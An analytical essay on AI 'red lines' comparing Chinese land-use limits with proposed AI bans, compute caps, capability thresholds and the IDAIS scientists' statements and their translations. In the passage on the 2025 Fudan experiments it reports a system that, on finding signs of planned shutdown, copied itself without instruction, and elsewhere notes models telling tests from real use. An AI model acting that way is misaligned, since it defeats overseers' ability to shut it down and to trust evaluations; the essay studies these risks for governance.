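Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His deadline is November 2027, almost a year after the Global Call's. A risk-management framework also need not include any bans.

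The campaign's organizers argue that a determined coalition can act without the great powers, as the countries behind the 1997 treaty against landmines did. That precedent is weaker for AI. A country that gives up landmines removes them from its own arsenal whatever the United States or China does. A ban on self-replicating AI by Norway and Canada would not stop a laboratory in California or Hangzhou from building it, though the two countries might keep it out of their markets.

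### What twenty jurisdictions already forbid

National laws might give negotiators something to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looks for such material in laws, draft laws, guidance and strategies published up to 30 July 2026. It covers places that host no developer of the most advanced models, among them the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya. One of the five researchers works for The Future Society, but the results are not favourable to its campaign.

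One paper identifies 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI and sorts them by target. A *use* prohibition forbids an application, a *capability* prohibition forbids a system from having a certain ability, and an *outcome* prohibition forbids a harmful result, however it comes about.

| Target | Prohibitions | In binding law | Name a way to detect breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 90 | About half | About half |
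| Capability | 24 | A fifth | Two fifths |
| Outcome | 13 | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |

Schwab and colleagues see a mismatch with the international debate, which they describe as largely about capabilities. This overstates the difference a little, since six of the Global Call's ten examples are bans on uses. The gap is much clearer for the most catastrophic dangers. Of all the prohibitions, one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. (The study left out defence and national security, so some rules on weapons may be missing.)

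Legislatures have preferred to ban uses of AI rather than capabilities because they are accustomed to regulating what people and companies do, and they had criminal and online-safety laws ready to extend to AI. The drawback is that authorities can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has misused the system, whereas they could test for a capability before release.

More than half of the 127 prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach. Those that do most often make the regulated organization responsible for monitoring itself. Only about eight identify an outside monitor, such as a certification body in Dubai's financial centre. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no means of detection, a larger share than among the conditional bans. Absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, while conditional bans belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors.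 China's ecological red line, with its permits and satellite monitoring, is of the conditional type.

Jurisdictions that address the same danger forbid different things. On loss of control, ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India's guidelines call for a person to approve critical autonomous actions, and under the EU's code of practice, developers should not proceed in certain conditions. An AI agent that deceived its users but had a working kill switch would violate the Emirati rule and might satisfy the New South Wales one.

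## From a stated ban to a measured limit

The table compares the ecological protection red line (a boundary on a map), the farmland red line (a number), and an AI ban of the kind the Global Call's organizers want.

| Part | Ecological red line (map) | Farmland red line (number) | AI ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Building and other activity inside an area | The national total, at least 1.8 billion mu | What an AI system does, or what people do with it |
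| Who sets it | Provinces draw it and the State Council approves it | The central government sets the total and passes quotas down | Nobody with authority so far; scientists and campaigners propose it |
| How anyone detects a breach | Satellites, aircraft and ground sensors | A survey that adds up the fields | Tests before release, then monitoring and incident reports |
| Exceptions | Listed activities and national major projects | Approved building on farmland | None for a good cause, though some versions let a person authorize the act |
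| Offsets | None in Shanghai's or Beijing's rules | Replacement land of matching quantity and quality | None |
| Revision | The State Council approves a new course for the line | The authority that approved a plan can change its target | A new agreement among those who accepted the ban |
| Consequences | Penalties, repair of the site, and questions for local officials | An order to add farmland, and a freeze on new land conversions | Proposed: no release, or a shutdown |

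Offsets let China promise to keep its farmland while its cities grow, because a city that builds on a rice paddy can pay for another one. If an AI system helped someone make and release a pathogen, the developer could not make up for it by preventing an outbreak elsewhere, since that would not help the people already infected. So negotiators who want a reluctant government to accept an AI ban can't offer it the flexibility that a Chinese province has.

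The two kinds of red line differ almost as much in how violations are detected. A satellite can photograph a quarry in a protected forest, but nobody can tell from an AI model's weights whether it could hack into a power station. Testers have to set the model tasks and infer the ability from the results. A success proves the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers chose the wrong tools or instructions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

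Engineers in older industries deal with uncertainty by listing the ways a system can fail and estimating the odds of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that this works poorly for AI because nobody can specify all the failures in advance, which is much the same reason that led Russell to list forbidden acts instead. It adds that a model can fail in ways that hide the error. The paper traces AI red lines partly to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as needing "prohibition rather than managed mitigation". China's land rules are mostly managed mitigation. But anyone who enforces an AI prohibition also has to decide what evidence counts as a breach, which usually means measuring something.

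### One ban, written two ways

Self-replication is a good example, because it commonly appears among the few red lines in international statements on AI safety.

As an absolute ban it needs one sentence: no AI system may make a working copy of itself without explicit human approval.

An inspector could enforce a ban on AI systems copying themselves without approval only after a copy existed, and by then the copy might be running on a computer that nobody knew about. The ban also leaves "approval" undefined. Companies already use AI agents that start other agents to split up a job, and it is unclear whether an engineer who switched that feature on in January approved a copy made in June.

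A threshold takes longer to write. A regulator might adopt the following rules, in which the numbers are only illustrations:

1. Before release, an outside laboratory gives the system 30 chances to copy itself in a sealed environment. A copy counts if it runs independently and can do everything the original can.
2. One success puts the system over the threshold.
3. The developer must then apply for approval. It has to show that the system cannot reach its own weights in normal use, and that staff could find and stop any copy.
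4. If a system copies itself without approval outside the test, the developer shuts down the system and its copies and warns other countries' regulators within a day.
5. The regulator reviews the test every six months.

Step 4 keeps the original ban, and the other steps warn people before a system reaches it. The drawback is that the threshold, like the Global Call's version of the ban, also covers systems that could copy themselves but never would.

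Whether a system passes can depend on the number of trials. A system that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten trials in a row (0.9 to the power of 10) and so passing the test. With 30 trials, the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

### Did AI systems cross the line in 2024?

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported that two AI systems had already crossed that line. One used a model from Meta and the other a model from Alibaba, both free to download. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, told each system to replicate itself and then left it alone. They counted a trial as a success if it produced a separate, running copy. The system with Meta's model succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and the one with Alibaba's model in 9 of 10. Neither system refused in any trial. Some trials failed because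 of clumsy mistakes, such as a system shutting down its own model.

In March 2025 the group reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). One of the 11 used a model small enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

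Each system had only ten trials, so a rate of 10 per cent means a single success, and 5 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19 and 81 per cent. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact rates, since one genuine success shows that a system can do it. But the trials don't rule out that the other 21 systems can do it too.

Whether the 2024 systems crossed a red line depends on how the line is worded. They did not break the absolute ban, because the researchers had approved and even ordered the copying. Under the illustrative threshold, one success would have been enough to cross the line. The group worded its text more carefully than its title, writing that the systems "have the capability to surpass the red line".

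The 2025 experiments came closer to a breach of the ban itself. In one staged scenario, a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people meant to shut it down. Pan and colleagues report cases in which it then copied itself elsewhere without explicit instructions to do so.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models and reported little risk of self-replication. Differences between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. The companies mostly tested separate sub-tasks, while the Fudan group tested the whole task and used software that made the model plan further ahead. The group also chose downloadable models, because a copy that relied on a company's server would stop working when the company switched the server off. That was sensible for the experiment, but it removed what may be the hardest step for a commercial model, copying its own weights without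 permission.

Other testers have been more cautious. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives results for five leading models in the third quarter of 2025. The models did best at the early stages of replication, such as obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto other computers and keep their access. AISI adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being asked.

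In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that no model it tested had crossed a red line in any of seven risk areas. Seven months earlier, researchers in the same city had announced that two systems had crossed one. The two groups probably disagreed more about where the line lay than about what models could do.

All these results are old by the standards of AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the laboratory's assessment. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced that risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

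### A yellow line before the red one

The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses two lines. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper that underlies its safety research, proposed a "yellow line" to warn that a system was approaching a red one. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and those above it stricter safeguards.

The laboratory and Concordia AI built both lines into their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. They released it in July 2025 and updated it to version 2.0 in July 2026. (TC260's framework, also numbered 2.0, is a different document.) As Tse and colleagues restate the current version, a red line is an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line is an early-warning indicator. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

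Developers use the lines to place each model in one of three zones. Tse and colleagues adapt the zones for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download:

| Zone | General rule | For an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and obtain authorization | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend release until a new evaluation |

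The outcome is forbidden absolutely, but a developer can still release a model that falls in the red zone after reducing the risk and testing the model again, if the new result is acceptable.

Open weights make the yellow zone harder to manage. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model. It loses all three controls once it publishes the weights, so nobody can recall a model that later turns out to belong in the red zone. Other people can also remove the model's safety training with a little further training. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model, and to set the danger threshold lower than for a closed model.

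Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is an example of a staged release. In August 2026, citing the risk of misuse, the company let vetted security partners test the model first. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the guide, so this is the company's account of its own conduct.

Tse and colleagues also make the threshold depend on how well a society could withstand the harm. A model that helps attackers find software flaws might be tolerable only where defenders can repair them quickly. This approach is reasonable for a service sold in one country but harder to apply to published weights, which reach the least prepared country as easily as the best prepared. It also conflicts with Russell and his co-authors' view that a red line should apply in the same way everywhere.

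Testing one model at a time can miss risks that build up. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk across successive releases may add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable. China's farmland total, by contrast, reflects the combined effect of many small losses but can hide a serious loss in one place.

A test can be a loose measure of what a red line prohibits. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), one biological red line in the 2025 version was "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The prescribed tests included WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which consist largely of multiple-choice questions. A model might answer these well and still give little help to someone who had never worked in a laboratory.

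### Why researchers disagree about red lines

AI researchers raised this difficulty in interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split over whether red lines were a good way to deal with it.

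The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments if someone crossed it. This definition is closer to a threshold than a ban, and the researchers still found such a limit hard to specify. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger.

Suppose governments fear an AI system that improves itself faster than people can follow. A ban on "runaway self-improvement" describes the fear well, but no inspector could measure it. A rule that no model may score above 80 per cent on a particular test of AI research is easy to check. But a model that scored higher might be harmless, while one that scored 70 per cent might be very good at some part of research that the test left out. A broad definition of self-improvement could also cover routine software work. If an AI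 system speeds up a compiler, a program that developers use to build other software, and they then use it to build the next model, the system has arguably helped to improve itself.

Some researchers doubted that anyone could enforce such a line. One at a leading company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and others thought it would take unjustifiable surveillance. Another worry was that a line set too early could block useful work, while one set too late would be useless. A former company researcher was more favourable, calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule may be crude, but a company can't easily argue its way out of following it.

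Almost all the researchers favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research. Reports would help governments notice a danger, but deciding what to do about it could still easily turn into an argument about thresholds.

The sample was small and not random, so the participants' reasons are more informative than the numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 agreed to take part, and they make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe.

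### Limits on computing power

One way to avoid the problem of testing models is to limit something physical. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a treaty that would cap the amount of computation used to train a model. They want to delay AI that greatly surpasses people until someone can build it safely.

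The treaty would set its limits in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be banned. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would have covered some well-known models of 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using existing models.

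This is the AI proposal that most resembles a Chinese administrative red line. It has a numerical limit, a range in which officials approve individual cases, and an authority led by the United States and China that can revise the limits. Unlike the farmland total, though, it applies to each training run separately, so a company could not offset one oversized run by making the next one smaller.

Inspectors can also count chips more easily than they can measure a model's abilities. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

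A rough calculation shows how the chip rule supports the training limits. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a developer might get half of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen chips would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about two weeks and 10<sup>24</sup> in about four years. A small, hidden group of chips could therefore complete a run that should have had approval, but a banned run would take years.

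A limit on computing measures danger only indirectly. If better methods made training three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run at the limit would produce a model that would take 27 times as much computing today. Scher and colleagues expect such progress, so they would let governments change the limits and would also restrict some AI research, though research is much harder to monitor than a building full of chips.

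### Limits on capability

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting capability itself. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki wanted the industry to adopt shared limits, with "perplexity" as a common measure. A week later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called on laboratories to agree on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

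A laboratory that reached one of OpenAI's limits could continue past it by showing that its safeguards were good enough, whereas a ban on self-replication is meant to hold indefinitely. The main difficulty would be deciding who judges the safeguards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. For a passage of *N* pieces, to which the model gave the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, the formula is:

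perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four words of a short sentence, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

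Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it is a single number that testers can calculate for any model whose probabilities they can see, provided that everyone uses the same text and allows for differences in how models divide it up. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) notes that the limits could rest only partly on perplexity, which would leave room for other tests.

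But perplexity would be easy to manipulate. Suppose a model gives the right next word a probability of 90 per cent. If its developer adjusts it to give 80 per cent instead, its perplexity on that word rises from 1.11 to 1.25, and it looks weaker even though it still picks the same word.

A perplexity limit might also lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks well. This can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text. A laboratory could stay within the limit while its models became more capable, much as a Chinese property developer could pass the cash test by paying its builders late.

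## The term in joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

AI scientists from China and the West agreed on five red lines for AI at the second IDAIS meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. About two dozen people signed the statement, including three Turing Award winners (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao), the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

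### Five bans, one with an approval clause

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives each red line a sentence or two:

| Subject | What no AI system should do | Where someone must use judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system at least as capable, without "explicit human approval and assistance" | Who approves, and how much help counts |
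| Power seeking | Act to "unduly" increase its power and influence | How much is undue |
| Weapons | "Substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons treaty | How much help is substantial |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | What counts as serious |
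| Deception | Be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other lines | How often is consistently |

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, so a developer could cross one by building a model that has the ability, even if the model has never harmed anyone. The line on power seeking forbids only actions, perhaps because nobody knows how to build a useful agent that can't gain influence.

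The red line on replication allows a system to copy itself if people approve and assist. Shanghai's rules for protected land also allow otherwise forbidden activities with approval, but they specify which office grants approval and which documents it requires. The scientists did not specify who must approve replication or what documents are needed.

The Beijing line on self-copying can be read as requiring both "approval and assistance" or only one of them. The Fudan University researchers told AI systems to copy themselves and then left them alone, so the systems had approval but no assistance. The systems crossed the line if both are required, but if either is enough, the trials don't settle whether they did. Requiring both is the stricter reading and fits the line's purpose better, because people would struggle to stop a system that can copy itself without help.

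The qualifiers are equally open to interpretation. An AI assistant that asks for access to a second mailbox gains a little power, and somebody has to decide whether that is undue. "Substantially" needs a baseline, since the same advice helps a novice more than a trained virologist. A system that fooled its inspectors one time in five would hardly be doing so "consistently", but it would have a 67 per cent chance of fooling them at least once in five independent inspections (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>).

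All five red lines use the word "should", which fits the scientists' role, since they can propose rules but have no authority to make them. They called the list "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at later meetings.

### Registration, audits and proof

The scientists added a plan for enforcing the red lines:

1. Governments immediately require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration should let a government see the most advanced AI within its borders and stop people from distributing or running dangerous models.
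2. National regulators adopt requirements that are aligned worldwide. An international audit checks each country's rules, and access to global markets depends on the result.
3. Developers have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

They also wanted researchers to work out how to measure each red line before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing it. They asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

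Under the second step, auditors would judge a country's rules, not a company's model. A developer in a country whose regulations failed the audit would lose its foreign customers even if its own model was perfectly safe, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for stricter rules at home. China's freezes on land applications similarly affect builders who obeyed the rules.

The third step does not set a standard of proof. The scientists listed both tests and mathematical proofs as examples, and so avoided a choice between them that would have decided whether anyone could release a leading model.

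The Beijing statement combines five bans with a plan for thresholds, registers and audits, so it supports both the absolute and the administrative sense of "red line".

### Venice adds a warning before the line

At their next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists turned to enforcement of the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) made the burden of proof firmer. It says that developers of the most advanced AI "must demonstrate" to national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined" in Beijing.

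Red lines were no longer the main subject in the Venice statement. The phrase occurs three times there, compared with twelve times, counting the title, in the shorter Beijing statement. The new idea was an "early-warning threshold", a level of capability that indicates a model may cross a red line or come close to it. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded it, a government could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it.

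This is essentially the Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line. Two of the laboratory's researchers signed in Venice, so the idea may well have passed between the two groups. But it is also common in Western companies' safety policies, which the scientists said they were trying to harmonize.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called the result the group's most substantive consensus. (Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting.)

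### What the translators kept and changed

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) prints an official Chinese translation of the Venice statement, followed by the text it labels the English original. AIR is Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, whose founding dean, Zhang Ya-Qin, helped start IDAIS.

The translators always translated "red line" as 红线, never as 底线, and also used 红线 for the limits agreed in Beijing. In the sentence about developers, they translated "cross" as 逾越, the verb in Yao Xu's phrase for "uncrossable red lines". A Chinese reader would take that sentence as a strict prohibition, under which developers must prove (必须…证明) that their systems will not cross the line.

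Other wording differs more between the two languages. The table compares passages from the Venice statement with two from the London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) also prints in both languages.

| Meeting | English | Official Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Venice | States "must go further" | States "need to" (需要) take bigger steps |
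| Venice | Above the warning thresholds, stricter safeguards "are needed" | "We must" (必须) adopt them |
| Venice | In the summary, developers make a safety case "prior to deploying" a highly capable model | Developers make the case once a model passes the threshold, with no mention of deployment |
| Venice | "Tripwires" | "Early-warning trigger points" (预警触发点), and later "early-warning mechanisms" (预警机制) |
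| London | Some damage "is now likely" | Some damage is now "hard to avoid" (难以避免) |
| London | "Trillions of dollars and millions of lives" | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |

The translators weakened one "must" and added another where the English has none. A reader of only the Chinese summary of the Venice plan might think that a developer could submit its safety case after releasing the model, although a later passage on expert approval puts the check before deployment. The figures in the last row are wrong in one language or the other.

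The translators had a ready Chinese equivalent for "red line" but no obvious one for "safety case", a term from British engineering practice. They rendered "safety case" as a "highly credible argument" (高度可信的论证), a "safety case" (安全案例) and, most often, a "safety report" (安全报告). A safety report is a weaker requirement, because a company can report on its safety tests without arguing that the model is safe.

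Small qualifiers can also change meaning in translation. In London, "substantial" help with virology became 显著 ("marked") help, while "meaningful" help became 实质性 ("substantive"). A translator could defend either adjective for the Beijing ban on "substantially" helping weapon designers. A regulator applying the ban might look for a large improvement in test scores if it said 显著, but for help that made a practical difference if it said 实质性.

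One sentence from the first IDAIS meeting, held near Oxford in October 2023, has two Chinese versions. In it, the scientists warned of "unacceptable risks" from uncontrolled AI development. The organizers' Chinese text uses 不可接受, "unacceptable", but Tsinghua AIR printed 不可容忍, "intolerable". Safety engineers sometimes tolerate a risk for its benefits without finding it acceptable, so "intolerable" could cover fewer risks, though nobody appears to have objected to the difference.

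### Shanghai sharpens the term and London drops it

The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

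"Must never" is firmer than the Beijing statement's "should", and "verifiable" adds a condition that several of the Beijing red lines would not meet, most obviously the one on undue power. The Global Call asked for "clear and verifiable" red lines two months later. The ban is also narrower in one respect, because it covers a system's actions but not its mere abilities. The signatories included Pan Xudong, whose group at Fudan had reported the self-replication trials.

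The organizers' website introduces the Shanghai statement with different extracts in English and Chinese. The English extract is a warning that some AI systems already show the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' control. The Chinese extract gives the goal of ensuring alignment and human control for the sake of human welfare. For the three earlier meetings, the site shows the same passage in both languages.

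The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, produced a statement that contains neither "red line" nor 红线. The scientists wrote mainly about criminals, terrorists and other people outside government who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reached one would have to be tested, and its developer would have to delay its release if the risk warranted it. The thresholds would rest on a "legal compact" and not only on voluntary promises.

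The delays would be "not necessarily permanent". They would give software makers time to repair the flaws that a model could find, after which the developer might release the model. For biology, the scientists proposed graded oversight modelled on biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous microbes. These managed limits resemble the approach used in Chinese ecological zoning.

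The change of subject explains part of the change of vocabulary, since the scientists mention loss of control only briefly, as a future danger. Another reason may be that AI was approaching limits they had set in Beijing. There they had said that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. Two years later, they wrote that some leading systems could carry out attacks that had once taken specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. They also cited controlled studies in which AI gave "substantial" help with virology, a word close to the one they had used in Beijing about help with weapons.

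So at least one of the five lines was probably close to being crossed, and banning an ability does little once several companies have built it. The London statement does not mention the Beijing lines, and no reason was given for leaving the term out.

### Did the familiar word help?

Chinese officials had used 红线 ("red line") for farmland and forests for years, so a proposal for AI red lines would not have sounded foreign to them. Evidence that this familiarity helped could include an official saying so, an earlier draft that used a different term and failed, or a clear spread of 红线 into official AI policy after March 2024.

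The main evidence is the organizers' own account. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Event organizers tend to report favorable reactions, and these organizers don't name the officials or report what they liked. The organizers also say the discussion focused on the need for international cooperation, which Chinese leaders were already promoting. MIRI dates China's signals of willingness to work on global AI governance to at least 2017.

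Publicity in China gives the idea little support. Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024), a short English notice, calls the Beijing meeting a forum on "AI Security" and doesn't mention the red lines. The institute's Chinese news summary of the Venice meeting covers thresholds, audits and emergency plans, but 红线 appears only in the full statement printed below it.

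Gu (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, an article for the Global Times group's Chinese website, covered the Shanghai meeting and looked back at the Beijing one without using the term for either. Gu wrote instead that the Beijing scientists wanted to put a 紧箍咒 on AI. In the novel *Journey to the West*, this spell tightens a golden band around the Monkey King's head whenever he disobeys the monk he is supposed to protect. The monkey remains free to fight demons, and the monk decides when to punish him. The spell is a fairly good image for human control of a powerful AI system, but it is quite different from a red line, which must never be crossed.

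Three items are a small sample, and other Chinese reporters may have led with the red lines. But if the term had been a large part of the appeal in China, a Tsinghua institute promoting the meetings would probably have used it more. Officials also did not clearly adopt the term for the dangers the scientists had in mind. 红线 does not appear in TC260's passages on loss of control or in Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026.

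The better evidence comes from Chinese experts outside government. Xue Lan signed the joint statement in Beijing and asked for clear red lines for AI at the Boao Forum a year later. Concordia AI took the Beijing list to ministers in Seoul, and later included red lines in its risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They plainly found the term useful, perhaps because Chinese readers knew it or because it was already the usual English term among the people they worked with.

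### Did it hide a disagreement?

People can also seem to agree because they use the same word for different things. Western scientists might have thought they were signing a ban, while their Chinese colleagues thought they were signing something more like the ecological red line, with its permits and movable boundary. If that had happened, signatories would probably have given incompatible accounts of the statement afterwards, or negotiators would have disagreed when they tried to write the details.

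No participant is known to have described such a misunderstanding. In the most relevant recollection, Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed in Beijing, described "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, according to Silicon UK. His remark is good evidence that the talks went smoothly, but the participants could have agreed quickly while still misunderstanding each other.

The best evidence for a difference between Chinese and Western scientists comes from Zeng, who signed in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The red lines that he and his colleagues proposed allow exceptions and revision, much as a managed limit does. However, Stuart Russell and his co-authors also considered an exception, for military systems, and in Venice both Chinese and Western scientists endorsed thresholds and expert approval. Scientists do disagree about how absolute a red line should be, but they don't divide by nationality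 in any obvious way.

The Chinese versions of the Venice and London statements were translated from English, which also makes confusion among the signatories less likely. Many of the Chinese signatories had worked in English for most of their careers, including Andrew Yao, who taught at American universities for decades. They would have known what "red line" usually means in English, regardless of its meaning in land-use plans.

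Misunderstanding is more plausible where officials encountered the red lines only in Chinese. A planning ministry official who heard a proposal for AI 红线 might have assumed that the details would include a list of exceptions, and Western visitors might have mistaken the official's enthusiasm for support for a flat ban. This is an inference from how Chinese ministries use the word, and no published record of the meeting is detailed enough to test it.

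People who run such talks worry about misunderstandings. *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Tsinghua CISS's summary of talks on international security, reports that participants traced misperceptions to different technical approaches and to one side knowing things the other does not. The same centre's glossary of AI risks shows that Chinese experts also look for gaps in vocabulary, though the gap it documents concerns 失控 ("loss of control") rather than "red lines".

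The English and Chinese versions of a footnote to the London statement give "non-state actors" different meanings. In English, the term includes people, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese version defines them as actors without a government's authorization. If an intelligence agency paid a private company to attack a foreign power grid, the company would fit the English definition because it is non-governmental, but not the Chinese one, because it would have a government's authorization.

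That difference could matter a great deal to diplomats, who often argue over attacks by contractors. It probably arose from an attempt to write clear Chinese, and there is no sign that the scientists disagreed about it. This account needs evidence such as a similar difference between the two versions of a red line.

A hidden disagreement would be fairly easy to test for. An interviewer could ask every signatory about the same case, in which a company wants its AI agent to copy itself across thousands of computers to stop a destructive virus, and its government is willing to approve. If Chinese signatories mostly accepted the approval and Western ones mostly rejected it, the shared term would have hidden a disagreement between them. If both groups split in the same way, the problem would be that the Beijing text doesn't specify who may approve.

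### Would another word have done as well?

Perhaps the scientists already agreed on what they feared and would have signed much the same list under another heading. If so, they could agree without the term, and the reasons governments gave for holding back would be unrelated to it.

The London text is the clearest example of agreement without the term "red lines". All four founders of IDAIS (Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin) took part in the London meeting, and the scientists and policy experts there jointly signed the text, which calls on the United States and China in particular to coordinate. Scholars have also used the term "guardrails". *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* (Zhang, 2026) reports that scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere launched a project called "Building Global Consensus on AI Guardrails" in January 2026. The metaphor is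 milder than a red line because a guardrail keeps a car on the road and lets it continue, and Chinese and American scholars were evidently comfortable with it.

Agreement was also easier to reach in London. Neither government wants terrorists to shut down its hospitals, and the scientists framed the danger as one that comes from other people, whereas a ban on self-improving AI would restrain each country's own leading companies. That agreement therefore doesn't prove that scientists could have agreed on the Beijing list under a different name, though the near-identical concerns in the earlier statements suggest they could have.

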